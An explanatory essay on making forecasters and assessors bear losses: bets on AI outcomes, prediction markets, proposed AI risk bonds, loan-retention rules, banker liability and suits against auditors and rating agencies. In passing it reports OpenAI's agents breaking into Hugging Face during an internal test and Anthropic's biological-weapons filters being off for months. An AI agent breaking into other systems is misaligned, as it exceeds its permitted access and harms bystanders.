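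The sceptic runs the risk that the pessimist will default. To be certain of repaying $1,000, the pessimist would have to set aside $676 at 4% interest, which is more than the sceptic paid, so the bet is useful to the pessimist only if they spend the money. If the sceptic thinks a surviving pessimist is only 70% likely to pay, the most the sceptic should offer falls from $669 to $468. If that likelihood is below about 50%, no payment suits both.

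Small bets between people with reputations to protect mostly avoid this problem, but then the money hardly matters. Caplan and Yudkowsky would both be more embarrassed by being wrong about the end of the world than by losing $200, though only Yudkowsky could experience that embarrassment, because Caplan is wrong only if the world ends.

### How a prediction market sets a price

A prediction market lets many people bet on one question by trading shares. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens, and a No share pays $1 if it doesn't. When one trader offers 22 cents for Yes and another offers 78 cents for No, the market collects the $1 it will pay the winner.

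Someone who thinks the event is 30% likely expects to gain 8 cents on every Yes share they buy at 22 cents. They have a reason to keep buying until the price reaches 30 cents or they have bet as much money as they are willing to risk. Someone who thinks it is 15% likely will buy No. The price settles where demand for Yes and No balances, and traders read 22 cents as a 22% chance.

A trader profits only by being right when the price is wrong, whereas reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting the consensus. In early summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Anyone who could buy Yes shares at 5 cents then would have got back 20 times their stake by September.

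Large profits attract skilled forecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a company whose AI forecaster reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, one of the two biggest prediction markets. Alexander believes the story. But those profits came from other traders, and people who keep losing to machines may leave. That could make prices less accurate, because markets with more bettors tend to be more accurate (Asterisk, 2026).

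### What markets have shown about AI

Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, ran a market on whether AI would win gold at the 2025 mathematical olympiad. Comments on the market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, show its price between 63% and 70% at different times, and one user noted that real-money markets were at about 30%. The play-money traders looked more accurate when the models reached the gold score, but they may have been answering an easier question, because the real-money markets seem to have had stricter rules about which systems counted.

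Those rules also make the following year's price a poor measure of AI's ability. Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* resolves according to whether either of two named projects, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, shows that an AI has won. By August 2026 a Yes share cost about 22 cents. Traders had little reason to doubt that AI was good enough, since two companies' models had reached the gold score a year earlier. More likely they doubted that either project would announce a winner.

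A contract on the same question had cost 78 cents in April. But a tracking page, also titled *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, listed only $2,600 in standing offers and $1.82 of trading over the previous day. In a market that thin, one person with a few hundred dollars can move the price, and others may not bother to move it back.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis caused a similar problem. In October 2025, a tiny Manifold market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, gave a 3% chance to a proof by AI and 8% to one by humans and AI together. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035. But the market's rules require peer review and publication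 in a prestigious journal, so someone who correctly predicted the proof could still lose if the journal publishes it after the deadline.

Better rules reduce disputes but can't prevent them all. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, discusses a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be "out of power", defined to include being prevented from fulfilling his duties. It raises the question of whether getting stuck in a lift for half an hour and missing a key meeting would count. Terms such as "AI accident" or "loss of control" leave far more room for argument.

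Prediction markets are also poor at pricing unlikely dangers. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening within a year, and a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen costs 95 cents. A trader who buys the contract expects 99 cents back, a gain of about 4%. If the platform pays no interest, the trader could do as well with a savings account. Traders therefore have little reason to correct the price, and a 1% danger can look like a 5% danger. The price of a bet that humanity will go extinct should be close to zero whatever the risk, because nobody would be alive to collect.

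Disease outbreaks show how hard these prices are to use. After hantavirus spread on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a pandemic that year. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that the price later fell to 5%, with about $14 million traded, and that researchers doubt how well markets forecast outbreaks. A drop that large could change an official's decision about whether to prepare, but it might reflect new evidence or just traders calming down.

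### Insiders and people who can cause the event

A safety researcher who has watched an unreleased model fail a test could make money by betting on that knowledge in a prediction market, and the bets would move the price towards the truth. *Prediction Markets Redux* points out that insider trading probably makes predictions better but can leave the other bettors feeling cheated.

Employers and prosecutors have acted against people accused of using inside information to bet against others. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. In May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged a Google engineer with fraud. Its *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket questions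 related to confidential Google data and made about $1.2 million. In September he asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

A company could run a prediction market for its own staff, using play money or company funds. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have tried internal markets, though the trials were small, according to Asterisk. An AI developer could let employees bet on whether a model will cause a serious incident within six months of release. The price could reveal doubts that nobody wanted to raise in a meeting, but managers would decide whether anyone outside the company saw it.

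A bettor can also have some control over the outcome. *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026) covers the case of a former soldier accused of betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid he had helped plan. *Prediction Markets Redux* puts his winnings at $400,000. The raid would surely have happened without his bet, but an engineer with shares that paid out after a data leak could cause the leak by weakening one filter, and one who had bet against a leak would have a reason to hide it. Limiting the size of bets reduces the temptation but also the reward for finding out the truth.

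### Bonds that lose money when AI fails

Insurers already sell *catastrophe bonds* to protect themselves against natural disasters. Investors' money goes into a locked account, usually for three to five years. If a defined event happens, such as a hurricane above a certain strength, the insurer uses the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back with more interest than a safe loan would have paid.

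Under a proposal for *AI risk bonds*, AI developers would sell similar bonds. If a developer's system caused a defined kind of harm, the locked money would go to the victims, who could get it quickly without having to prove in court that the developer had been careless.

The interest rate would depend on how dangerous investors thought the system was. For example, a developer might issue a one-year bond for $100 million when a safe loan pays 4%. Investors who see a 2% chance of losing everything, and who care only about average returns, need a rate r that satisfies 0.98 × (1 + r) = 1.04, which is about 6.1%. If they see a 5% chance, they need about 9.5%. A developer that could convince investors the risk was 2% rather than 5% would save about $3.4 million in interest.

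That gives the developer a reason to make the system safer before it sells the bond. Once the bond is sold, an accident costs the investors $100 million, but the developer loses nothing under the bond until it needs to sell another. This is the same moral hazard as before, except that investors bear the loss instead of the public. The developer would have more reason to be careful if it had to put some of its own money in the account.

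Under the proposal, each developer would define the harm that triggers its own bond, on the grounds that outsiders can't foresee how new AI systems will fail and any official list would soon be out of date. Investors would supposedly punish a vague or narrow definition by demanding more interest.

A vague trigger might well put off investors in a bond on AI outcomes, because they couldn't tell what they were risking. But they should like a narrow trigger, because they lose money only when it is met. In the economic model behind the proposal for these bonds, investors refuse to buy if the trigger is too easy to meet. The developer also benefits from a narrow trigger, because it pays less interest. Potential victims would want a broad one, but they take no part in the sale. If OpenAI had sold a bond in early 2026 that covered harm to its customers, the bond might not have paid out when OpenAI's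 agents broke into Hugging Face, because the harm came from an internal test and not from a product Hugging Face had bought.

Regulators could require every bond to cover a basic list of harms and let developers add to it. The list would still become outdated, but developers couldn't leave out the accidents they were most likely to cause.

### Where the money goes

A stake can give an assessor a reason to be careful without helping anyone the assessor has harmed. If the American economy does grow by 15% in a year, Moll and his partner will owe $240,000 to three people who expected it, and workers who lost their jobs to AI will get none of it. The money from each arrangement goes to different people:

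| Arrangement | Who pays after a miss | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Private bet | The assessor | The other bettor, or a charity |
| Prediction market | Traders who bet against the danger | Traders who bet on it |
| Developer's own deposit | The developer | Whoever the terms name |
| Bond sold to investors | The investors | Victims, if the trigger covers them |

Of bets, prediction markets and bonds, only a bond whose deposit goes to victims both takes money from the developer and compensates the people it harmed. Even that deposit could be far smaller than the damage.

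People who expect to lose from an event can sometimes protect themselves by betting that it will happen. A mathematics student who bet $500 on AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, at 5 cents a share, would have received $10,000 when it did, which could pay for some retraining. But the student would have needed to think of the bet, have $500 to spare, and find a market with enough sellers at that price. Bystanders such as Hugging Face or a swimmer in Toronto may not know which danger to bet on.

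### Who can afford to stake

Losing $10,000 would ruin some people and barely inconvenience others. Suppose people value each doubling of their money equally. A researcher with $20,000 in savings is 60% sure of a forecast, and someone offers an even bet of $10,000 on it. Winning would raise the researcher's savings to $30,000, a gain of 0.58 of a doubling, and losing would halve them, a loss of one doubling. The average gain, 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.35, is smaller than the average loss, 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the researcher should refuse, although a millionaire with the same belief should accept.

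If the public listened only to people who bet large sums on their forecasts, it would hear mostly from the rich, and people who declined to bet out of ordinary caution would look dishonest. Smaller stakes for people with less money would help. A university or charity could also fund a researcher's bet, but then it would bear any loss, and the researcher would risk only the funder's goodwill.

Betting that an unlikely danger will occur requires a much smaller stake than betting that it won't. An evaluator who thinks a model has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident could stake $20 against a developer's $980 and break even on average. A developer that publicly rates the danger at 0.1% should be willing to take the other side, because it would expect to win about $19. The developer must stake 49 times as much as the evaluator, and AI developers usually have more money than their critics.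 But a developer that privately doubts its own rating can decline the bet.

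## Making lenders and bankers keep part of the loss: the evidence from finance

A developer can decline a bet on its own safety rating, but American law requires firms that package loans and sell them to investors to keep at least 5% of the risk of default, with some exemptions. The rule has applied to home loans since December 2015 and to most other loans since December 2016. The 5% is a *retained stake*, a share of the possible loss that whoever judged or created the risk must keep. Bankers have held various kinds of stakes for much longer, so there is evidence on whether they work.

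### The case for a stake

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and the philosopher Constantine Sandis argue in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) that anyone whose actions could harm other people should have to bear some of the damage. They start from the premise that in some fields, including finance, a few rare disasters account for most of the losses. Track records reveal little about such disasters, and inspection doesn't help much either, because the person taking the risk knows more about it than the inspector. A builder who wants to cut corners, for example, will do it in the foundations, where nobody looks. Taleb and Sandis therefore want the builder to share the loss. Under the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, about 3,800 years old, a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner was put to death. They call this the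 best risk-management rule ever, though they would accept a financial penalty instead of death.

Their model of a manager's pay shows what can happen without a stake. Suppose a fund manager gets a $1 million bonus after each profitable year, and loses the job but nothing else after the first bad one. If p is the chance of a profitable year, the manager can expect p / (1 − p) bonuses before the job ends. With invented figures, two strategies might compare like this:

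| | Open risks | Hidden risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a profitable year | 60% | 95% |
| Profit in a good year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss in a bad year | $5 million | $300 million |
| Investors' average result per year | gain of $4 million | loss of $5.5 million |
| Manager's expected bonuses | $1.5 million | $19 million |

The size of the loss makes no difference to the manager, who would choose the hidden risk even if the bad year cost $3 billion. In practice the loss often grows, because investors put in more money after a run of good years.

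Taleb and Sandis expect a stake in the losses to deter people who knowingly hide a risk, and eventually to remove those who hide one unknowingly, as crashes remove bad drivers from the road. They also want forecasters to disclose their investments, which amounts to asking for a bet. But removal is slow when disasters are rare. The manager in the right-hand column would last 19 years on average, and investors would learn of the risk by losing $300 million.

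The main reply is that a stake also changes who is willing to judge and how cautious they are. Under Hammurabi's rule, a careful builder might refuse difficult jobs or leave the trade, while one who overrated his skill would carry on. Taleb and Sandis concede in a footnote that overconfident chief executives invest heavily in their own companies and may take more risk because of it. They claim that a stake is necessary but accept that it may not be enough.

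Those who stay may also become too careful. A lender who pays for bad loans but loses little by refusing good ones will turn away borrowers who would have repaid, much as an official blamed only for disasters will be too cautious. A fair test of making lenders share losses therefore has to count the good loans they refused as well as the losses they avoided.

### Lenders and the riskiest slice

In a *securitisation*, a firm called the sponsor gathers many loans into a pool and sells investors the right to the repayments. It usually divides the pool into slices. When borrowers default, the lowest slice absorbs the losses until nothing is left of it, and then the next slice up begins to lose money. A sponsor that must keep 5% can keep the lowest slice, a twentieth of every slice, or a mixture. For a $100 million pool, and ignoring interest and differences in the slices' market prices, its losses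 would be:

| Loss on the whole pool | Sponsor holds the lowest slice | Sponsor holds 5% of every slice |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $2 million | $0.1 million |
| $5 million | $5 million | $0.25 million |
| $40 million | $5 million | $2 million |

Holding the lowest slice gives the sponsor a strong reason to avoid ordinary defaults. But the sponsor loses nothing more once losses pass $5 million, so this kind of stake is weakest against the rare disasters that worry Taleb and Sandis.

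Before the 2008 crisis, specialist investors usually bought the lowest slice of commercial mortgage securities, which are backed by loans on offices, shops and other business property. These investors knew the property market and examined the loans. According to Furfine (2018), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, a sponsor that could not find such a buyer essentially had no deal. Investors in the higher slices could take some comfort in knowing that an expert would lose money first.

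The specialists who bought the lowest slices had often passed the loss on. Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019), in *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?*, traced sales of these slices into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool slices of other securitisations and divide them up again. Other investors could not see these sales. Where specialists had sold more of their stake, the higher slices were more likely to default, and sales within twelve months of the original deal accounted for the whole effect.

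Specialists may have sold their stakes in pools they already knew were bad, so the selling could have been a result of bad loans rather than a cause. To separate the two, Ashcraft and colleagues used differences in how easily specialists could get CDO funding. Defaults were also higher where easier access had led to more selling, which suggests that specialists who could sell off the risk had chosen their loans less carefully.

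*Design of Financial Securities* (Begley and Purnanandam, 2016) found a similar pattern in home loans. Pools with a larger first-loss slice had fewer late payments, even among loans that looked alike on paper. However, sponsors may choose to keep more of their loans when they know the loans are good. If so, a large stake would be a useful signal to investors, but the finding would not show that forcing sponsors to keep one makes them lend more carefully.

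### What the 5% rule changed

The American rule is a better test because sponsors did not choose when it began. It forbids them to sell the stake or hedge it through a deal that shifts the loss to someone else. In commercial mortgages, a specialist can hold the lowest slice instead of the sponsor, but must keep it for at least five years.

Furfine compared loans covered by the rule with exempt ones, before and after it took effect. Covered borrowers could borrow less against a given property, by about 3.6% of its value, and had more income to cover their payments. They also paid about 0.47 percentage points more in interest, or $47,000 a year on a $10 million loan, even though safer loans normally cost less. The covered loans ran into trouble less often than others with similar terms. Furfine published these results in August 2018, when the rule for commercial mortgages was less than two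 years old, so they can't show how the loans would do in a crash.

The form of the stake seems to matter to investors. Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi (2021) found that investors accepted lower returns on deals in which the whole stake was in the lowest slice. A study of European home loans, *The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior*, suggests that a stake also affects what lenders do after a borrower stops paying. Loans in which the lender kept a stake spent 12 fewer months in arrears and were 40% more likely to recover. The total saving was about €112 per loan per year.

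Some evidence supports the worry about excessive caution. *Risk Retention Rules and the Issuance of Commercial Mortgage Backed Securities* (2024) found that the American rule can slow the growth of bank lending. This slowdown is harmful only if the missing loans would have been worth making, and nobody can observe how they would have turned out.

Cheng (2023), in *Mandatory Retention Rules and Bank Risk*, studied 35 American banking groups that securitised home loans. After the rule, the share of their securitised loans that went bad fell by about 0.3 percentage points, but risk-weighted assets, which count riskier assets more heavily, rose by about two percentage points as a share of all assets. The banks seem to have become more careful with the loans they had to keep a share in and less careful elsewhere. The rise in risk-weighted assets remained when Cheng excluded the stakes the banks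 had to keep. He concludes that the required stake of 5% is too high, but this depends on his model, in which care and risk-taking rise together only when the required stake is above its best level.

Even when sponsors keep a much larger stake, their interests can conflict with those of other investors. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* (Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues, 2025) examines securities backed by short-term loans on properties that are being renovated or need tenants. The sponsors of these securities keep about 18% of each deal, including all the riskiest slices. When a loan gets into trouble, the sponsor often buys it back at full price, which protects the other investors as long as the sponsor can afford it.

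The sponsor's large stake gives it a reason to choose good loans, but also a reason to make bad loans look better and put off admitting losses. If the recorded value of the loans falls too far, the contract redirects cash from the sponsor's slice to investors in the safest slices. Sponsors that also controlled the firms handling the loans changed the terms of troubled loans more often and reported fewer defaults.

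### Bankers who could lose their wives' property

The effect of a banker's personal wealth on how a bank behaves is hard to study, because rich and poor bankers differ in many other ways. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, addressed this problem by studying New England bankers between 1867 and 1880. Under the older law, a wife's property could be used to pay her husband's debts. States then passed married women's property acts, which protected her property, but only if the couple married after the act. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have similar jobs and family wealth but very different amounts to lose. If each had $20,000 and had married a woman with $20,000, creditors could pursue the banker who married before the act for $40,000 and the one who married after it for only $20,000.

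Banks whose managers had married after an act that reduced their liability borrowed more relative to their capital, delayed recognising losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. In the depression of 1873 to 1878, these banks lost more capital and more deposits. These managers may also have been younger and less experienced, which could explain some of the difference. However, the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most, as we would expect if liability was the cause.

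The study also tested whether greater liability discouraged useful loans. Steam engines were an expensive new technology in 1870, and a banker afraid for his family's money might have refused to finance them. In a sample of about 1,000 manufacturers, Koudijs and colleagues found that firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but that it made no difference whether the bankers had married before or after an act. Greater liability apparently discouraged bad loans but not loans for steam engines. Steam was a fairly well understood investment by then, so the result may not extend to projects whose risks were harder to judge.

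### The chief executives who kept their shares

After the 2008 crisis, many people blamed pay schemes that had let bankers take risks with other people's money. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this explanation at 95 American banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth $35.6 million, more than eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held over $1 billion and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers over $900 million. Neither bank survived 2008 as an independent company.

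Banks whose chief executives had more to lose did worse in the crash, the opposite of what we would expect if their stakes had made them careful. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each stake by how many dollars the executive would gain from a 1% rise in the share price. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008, after controlling for the bank's size and some other differences. When they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank's shares, they found no clear link with returns.

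The executives bore the loss on their shares themselves. More than three-quarters reported no share sales over the two years, and the researchers found no hedges. Chief executives lost an average of about $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) set out the opposing view, that executives could profit from excessive risk at the expense of long-term shareholders. An executive who has already collected years of large bonuses and sold some shares can lose millions in a crash and still have gained overall, so executives' losses in 2008 don't prove that their incentives were good. But if bonuses had driven the risk-taking, banks that paid larger cash bonuses should have done worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that these banks did not do worse once they allowed for other differences between the banks.

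Large shareholdings may not have caused the poor results. A bank that had grown quickly on risky mortgages would have had a high share price in 2006, which would have made its chief executive's stake look large. The study is still strong evidence against the idea that a big enough shareholding makes a banker cautious.

### Why some stakes worked and others failed

New England's bankers took fewer risks when they had more to lose, but the bankers of 2006 did not. One difference is that a New England banker could also lose his family's money outside the bank, whereas a shareholder in 2006 could lose only the value of the shares. On average, the banks in the 2006 sample had $6.70 of shareholders' money for every $100 of assets. Shareholders would collect all the profit on the $100 but bear only the first $6.70 of any loss, and the rest would fall on lenders, depositors' insurers or taxpayers.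 An executive with more shares therefore had more to gain from a gamble as well as more to lose.

The executives also seem to have missed the danger. If Cayne thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything, he would have put the expected loss on his billion-dollar stake at about $1 million. A stake gives people a reason to examine a risk more closely, which helps when closer examination would reveal it. The specialists who bought commercial mortgages could examine each building and its rent. It was much harder for anyone to predict how thousands of mortgages would behave if house prices fell nationwide.

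How long the stake must be held also matters, because a specialist who could sell within a year had little reason to worry about a default in the fourth. The rule's five-year minimum largely fixes this, although many commercial mortgages run for ten years. Whoever holds the stake should not decide when a loss counts, since the sponsors in Broxterman and colleagues' study could keep cash flowing to themselves by delaying a revaluation.

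### AI developers' shareholders and staff

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, so the people who judge whether a model is safe often have a stake in the outcome. This stake is much more like the bank executives' stake than the New England bankers' liability. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and a launch would add $10 billion, unless it causes an accident that destroys the company and does $2 trillion of damage to everyone else. Staff who care only about the average value of their shares would favour launching if the chance of the accident was below 10/210, or about 4.8%. If we count the damage to outsiders but not any benefit to customers, the launch is worthwhile only if that chance is below 10/2,210, or about 0.5%. At a risk of 2%, the shares would give staff a reason to favour a launch that costs the world $34 billion on average.

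Giving staff more shares would not change either threshold. A penalty that reached beyond the shares could lower the staff's threshold, and the evidence from New England suggests that it might work even if it covered only a small part of the damage. For example, when someone approves a launch, the developer could hold back part of their pay for five years and cancel it if the model causes a listed incident. That person would need to be barred from insuring against the loss, and someone outside the company would have to decide whether an incident had occurred. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off on some platforms for eleven months before the company disclosed it, which would give an employee with ordinary shares enough time to sell them.

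Such a scheme would fit leaks of private data, unauthorised purchases and other failures that, like loan defaults, happen fairly often and soon after release. The people approving the launch can test for these problems, and a few years of results would show whether the tests worked. Outside investors also have money at risk, but they are in a worse position to judge because, unlike the mortgage specialists, they rarely get to examine the product before it goes on sale.

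The same penalty could be harmful if it applied to an outside evaluator. Staff with shares lose money when a needless delay holds up a product, so a penalty for missed dangers would balance their existing incentive to launch. An evaluator with no share in the profits would face only the penalty, and would do best to call every model dangerous or refuse the work. The evaluators most willing to accept the work might be those with the least money to lose or the most confidence in their own judgment.

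AI developers' staff already have a stake in avoiding human extinction that they can't sell or hedge, because they would die with everyone else. That gives them a reason to avoid the danger if they believe in it, but it does little to restrain a researcher who considers the danger negligible. If that researcher is wrong, no one will survive to learn from the mistake.

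## Suing the assessor: auditors and credit rating agencies

An outside evaluator of AI models usually has no stake in the profits or the risk, but people who relied on its work could try to sue it. Courts have handled similar claims against auditors, who check companies' accounts, and credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Third parties rely on both but have rarely recovered much when the work was careless.

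### When an auditor must answer to a stranger

In February 1924 the New York accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified that a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., was worth about $1.07 million. It was actually insolvent. One of Stern's employees had written $706,843 of imaginary sales into the ledger, and a junior accountant had included them in the total without checking. A finance company called Ultramares required a certified balance sheet before lending to Stern. It got one, made a series of loans and lost money when Stern went bankrupt in January 1925.

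A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576, but New York's highest court overturned the award in *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (Cardozo, 1931). Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge, accepted that the evidence supported a finding of negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. The accountants knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to lenders and had supplied 32 certified copies, but nobody had told them who the lenders would be or how much they would lend. If every copy had led to a loss as large as Ultramares's, the accountants would have owed $6 million for auditing a company that claimed to be worth about $1 million.

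EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* quotes Cardozo's warning that a "thoughtless slip or blunder" could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He therefore ruled that only the client who hired the accountants could sue them for ordinary negligence. Others could still sue for fraud. Cardozo thought extreme carelessness might amount to fraud, so the court gave Ultramares a new trial on that claim.

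English law protects strangers slightly more. The leading case is *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, read its audited accounts, bought more shares and taken it over. It then sued the auditors for negligence. The judges decided that the auditors were not liable to Caparo even if they had been negligent. An assessor owes a duty to a stranger only if it knows that its statement will reach that person, individually or as part of an identifiable group, for a particular kind of transaction, and that the person is very likely to rely on it. Caparo had no claim, even as an existing shareholder, because the law required the audit to help shareholders supervise the company at general meetings, not to help people decide whether to buy shares.

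Lord Bridge, one of the judges, contrasted this with a case about a surveyor who had valued a house for a mortgage lender. The surveyor knew that the buyer would see the valuation and probably rely on it, and the buyer had paid the fee. That surveyor did owe the buyer a duty of care. Lord Bridge also thought it unfair to let anyone claim the benefit of an expert's knowledge for any purpose they liked.

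### Free speech as a defence

American rating agencies also had a free speech defence. Courts have often treated a published rating as an opinion on a matter of public concern, which the First Amendment protects. To win, an investor had to show "actual malice", meaning that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Most investors could not show this without the agency's internal documents, and judges usually dismissed their cases before the agency had to hand those over.

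After mortgage-backed securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008, investors tried to get around this defence by suing the agencies as underwriters. Underwriters sell new securities to the public and can be liable for false statements in the sale documents. According to a 2010 article in Law Journal Newsletters, a federal judge in New York dismissed one such claim in February of that year, and courts dismissed at least five more.

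Investors had more success in court when the agency had given its rating only to a small group. In 2009, a judge in a case involving Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank ruled that the free-speech defence did not cover ratings sent to selected investors. She let the fraud claim continue partly because of messages between analysts at Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the two largest agencies. One analyst wrote of a different deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". In California, the state pension fund CalPERS won a ruling that agencies could be liable even for negligent ratings if the securities had been sold privately, as FOW's *CalPERS nets $130m as Moody’s settles mortgage case* reports.

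A rating that reaches more people can do more damage, but the people it harms find it harder to sue. A large audience makes the class of possible claimants indeterminate and strengthens the agency's claim to be taking part in public debate.

### Twelve councils and a AAA rating

In late 2006, twelve local councils in New South Wales, Australia, invested A$17 million in the Rembrandt notes, a complicated bet on companies' creditworthiness designed by the bank ABN Amro. S&P had given the notes its top rating, AAA. In less than two years, the councils lost more than 90% of their investment. They sued, and in 2012 the Federal Court of Australia found S&P liable. The international law firm Jones Day, in *Australian Federal Court Paves the Way for Actions against Financial Product Ratings* (2012), calls this the first known decision of its type in common law countries, whose legal systems descend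 from England's.

S&P appealed and lost. By then it accepted that the rating was flawed because it had assumed the notes were much less volatile than they were. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) explains why the judges thought S&P owed the councils a duty. S&P did not know the councils' names, but it knew that its rating was for people who might buy these particular notes, and that they would probably rely on it. Potential buyers had no other information about the notes' creditworthiness, and the councils could not have done the analysis themselves.

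These facts dealt with each of Cardozo's worries. The class was limited to buyers of the notes, the size of the issue limited how much they could lose, and the notes were due to be repaid after ten years. An ordinary company audit has none of these limits. The decision also may not help investors who can judge a product themselves or afford good advisers. CMS's *Financial lines*, a commentary from another law firm, predicts that these investors will find it much harder to establish a duty of care.

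The court made S&P, ABN Amro and another defendant each pay about A$5 million, a third of the councils' losses. ABN Amro had put improper pressure on S&P and misrepresented information that S&P used in its rating.

### What the agencies paid after 2008

S&P and its main rival, Moody's, reached their largest settlements over pre-crisis ratings between 2015 and 2017:

| Recipient | S&P paid | Moody's paid |
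|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | $687.5 million | $437.5 million |
| States and the District of Columbia | $687.5 million | $426.3 million |
| CalPERS, in its own lawsuit | $125 million | $130 million |
| Total | $1.5 billion | $994 million |

S&P's settlements cost roughly one and a half times its parent company's 2014 profit, which Carrier Management (2015) put at about $964 million. But the Justice Department had sued for $5 billion, according to DS News. About 45% of what the two agencies paid went to the federal government.

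Nobody can say exactly how much investors lost because of the ratings, since house prices would have fallen anyway and some investors would have bought the same securities with a lower rating. CalPERS's case allows a partial comparison of losses with compensation. It sued over a $1.3 billion investment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CalPERS settles with Moody's for $130 million in ratings case* (2016), and got $255 million from the two agencies. That was about a fifth of the investment, which may not have lost all its value. CalPERS also received $176 million from the states' settlement with S&P, but the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that it had still not recovered all its losses from inflated ratings.

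S&P's settlement depended on evidence of something worse than carelessness, and an agency that had honestly used a bad model would have been much harder to sue. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*, the company admitted that worries about its relationships with clients had influenced when it updated its rating model, and that relevant staff knew in 2007 that many of the mortgages behind the securities were overdue and that losses were probable.

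Some of the people who lost most had never relied on a rating. A federal prosecutor said the crash led to tens of thousands of foreclosures in her California district alone. Those homeowners were not parties to the sale of the securities made from their mortgages.

### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

The Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of American finance that Congress passed in July 2010, made rating agencies easier to sue for securities fraud. Investors had previously needed facts that strongly suggested fraud. Under the Act, they needed only facts that strongly suggested the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security, or to check important information with an independent source. Ordinary carelessness was still not enough. The Act also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to punish agencies.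 The SEC could bar an agency with inaccurate ratings from official recognition for a whole class of securities.

Companies file documents with the SEC before selling securities to the public, and auditors and other experts named in these documents can be liable for false statements in their part. Dodd-Frank also repealed an SEC rule that had exempted the major rating agencies from this liability.

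But a person becomes liable as an expert only after giving written consent. The agencies refused to let companies quote their ratings in the documents, and the market for asset-backed securities, including those backed by consumer loans and mortgages, froze. The SEC responded by suspending the new liability for these securities. The repeal still applied to ordinary corporate bonds, but it had little effect because the agencies refused consent there too.

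The SEC could not force rating agencies to put their names on the documents, though it could threaten them with penalties for bad ratings. According to Law Journal Newsletters, the agencies also began asking sellers of new asset-backed bonds to cover any damages the agencies might have to pay.

### Did ratings improve?

The rest of the Act still gave agencies reason to fear lawsuits and penalties. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang tested whether that fear made ratings more accurate. They compared ratings from before and after the Act, using 26,625 rating announcements made between January 2006 and May 2012 for the bonds of American non-financial companies. They adjusted for differences in the companies' debts, profits, size and share prices.

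Ratings became harsher after the Act for companies in the same condition. The odds that a bond would be rated speculative grade, the lower part of the scale, were 1.19 times as high as before. The odds of a false warning, here meaning a speculative-grade rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. A bond with a 40% chance of a false warning before the Act would have had about a 55% chance afterwards.

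Investors also reacted less to downgrades. Before the Act, a bond's price fell by an average of 1.023% around a downgrade, compared with 0.654% afterwards. The average fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.461% to 1.248%, though the evidence for that change was weaker. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

These findings depend heavily on the adjustments. The unadjusted share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%, and average ratings rose, because companies were recovering from the recession. Dimitrov and colleagues argue that ratings should have improved more than they did.

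Their measure of false warnings is also harsh. It counts a speculative rating as false if the bond does not default within a year, but such a rating does not mean that the bond will probably default that soon. The results were similar when the researchers allowed two years and counted only lower ratings. Very few speculative bonds defaulted within a year, so almost every speculative rating counted as a false warning, and we would expect the two odds to rise by similar amounts. They rose by 19% and 84%, which suggests that the size of the effect depends a lot on the statistical model.

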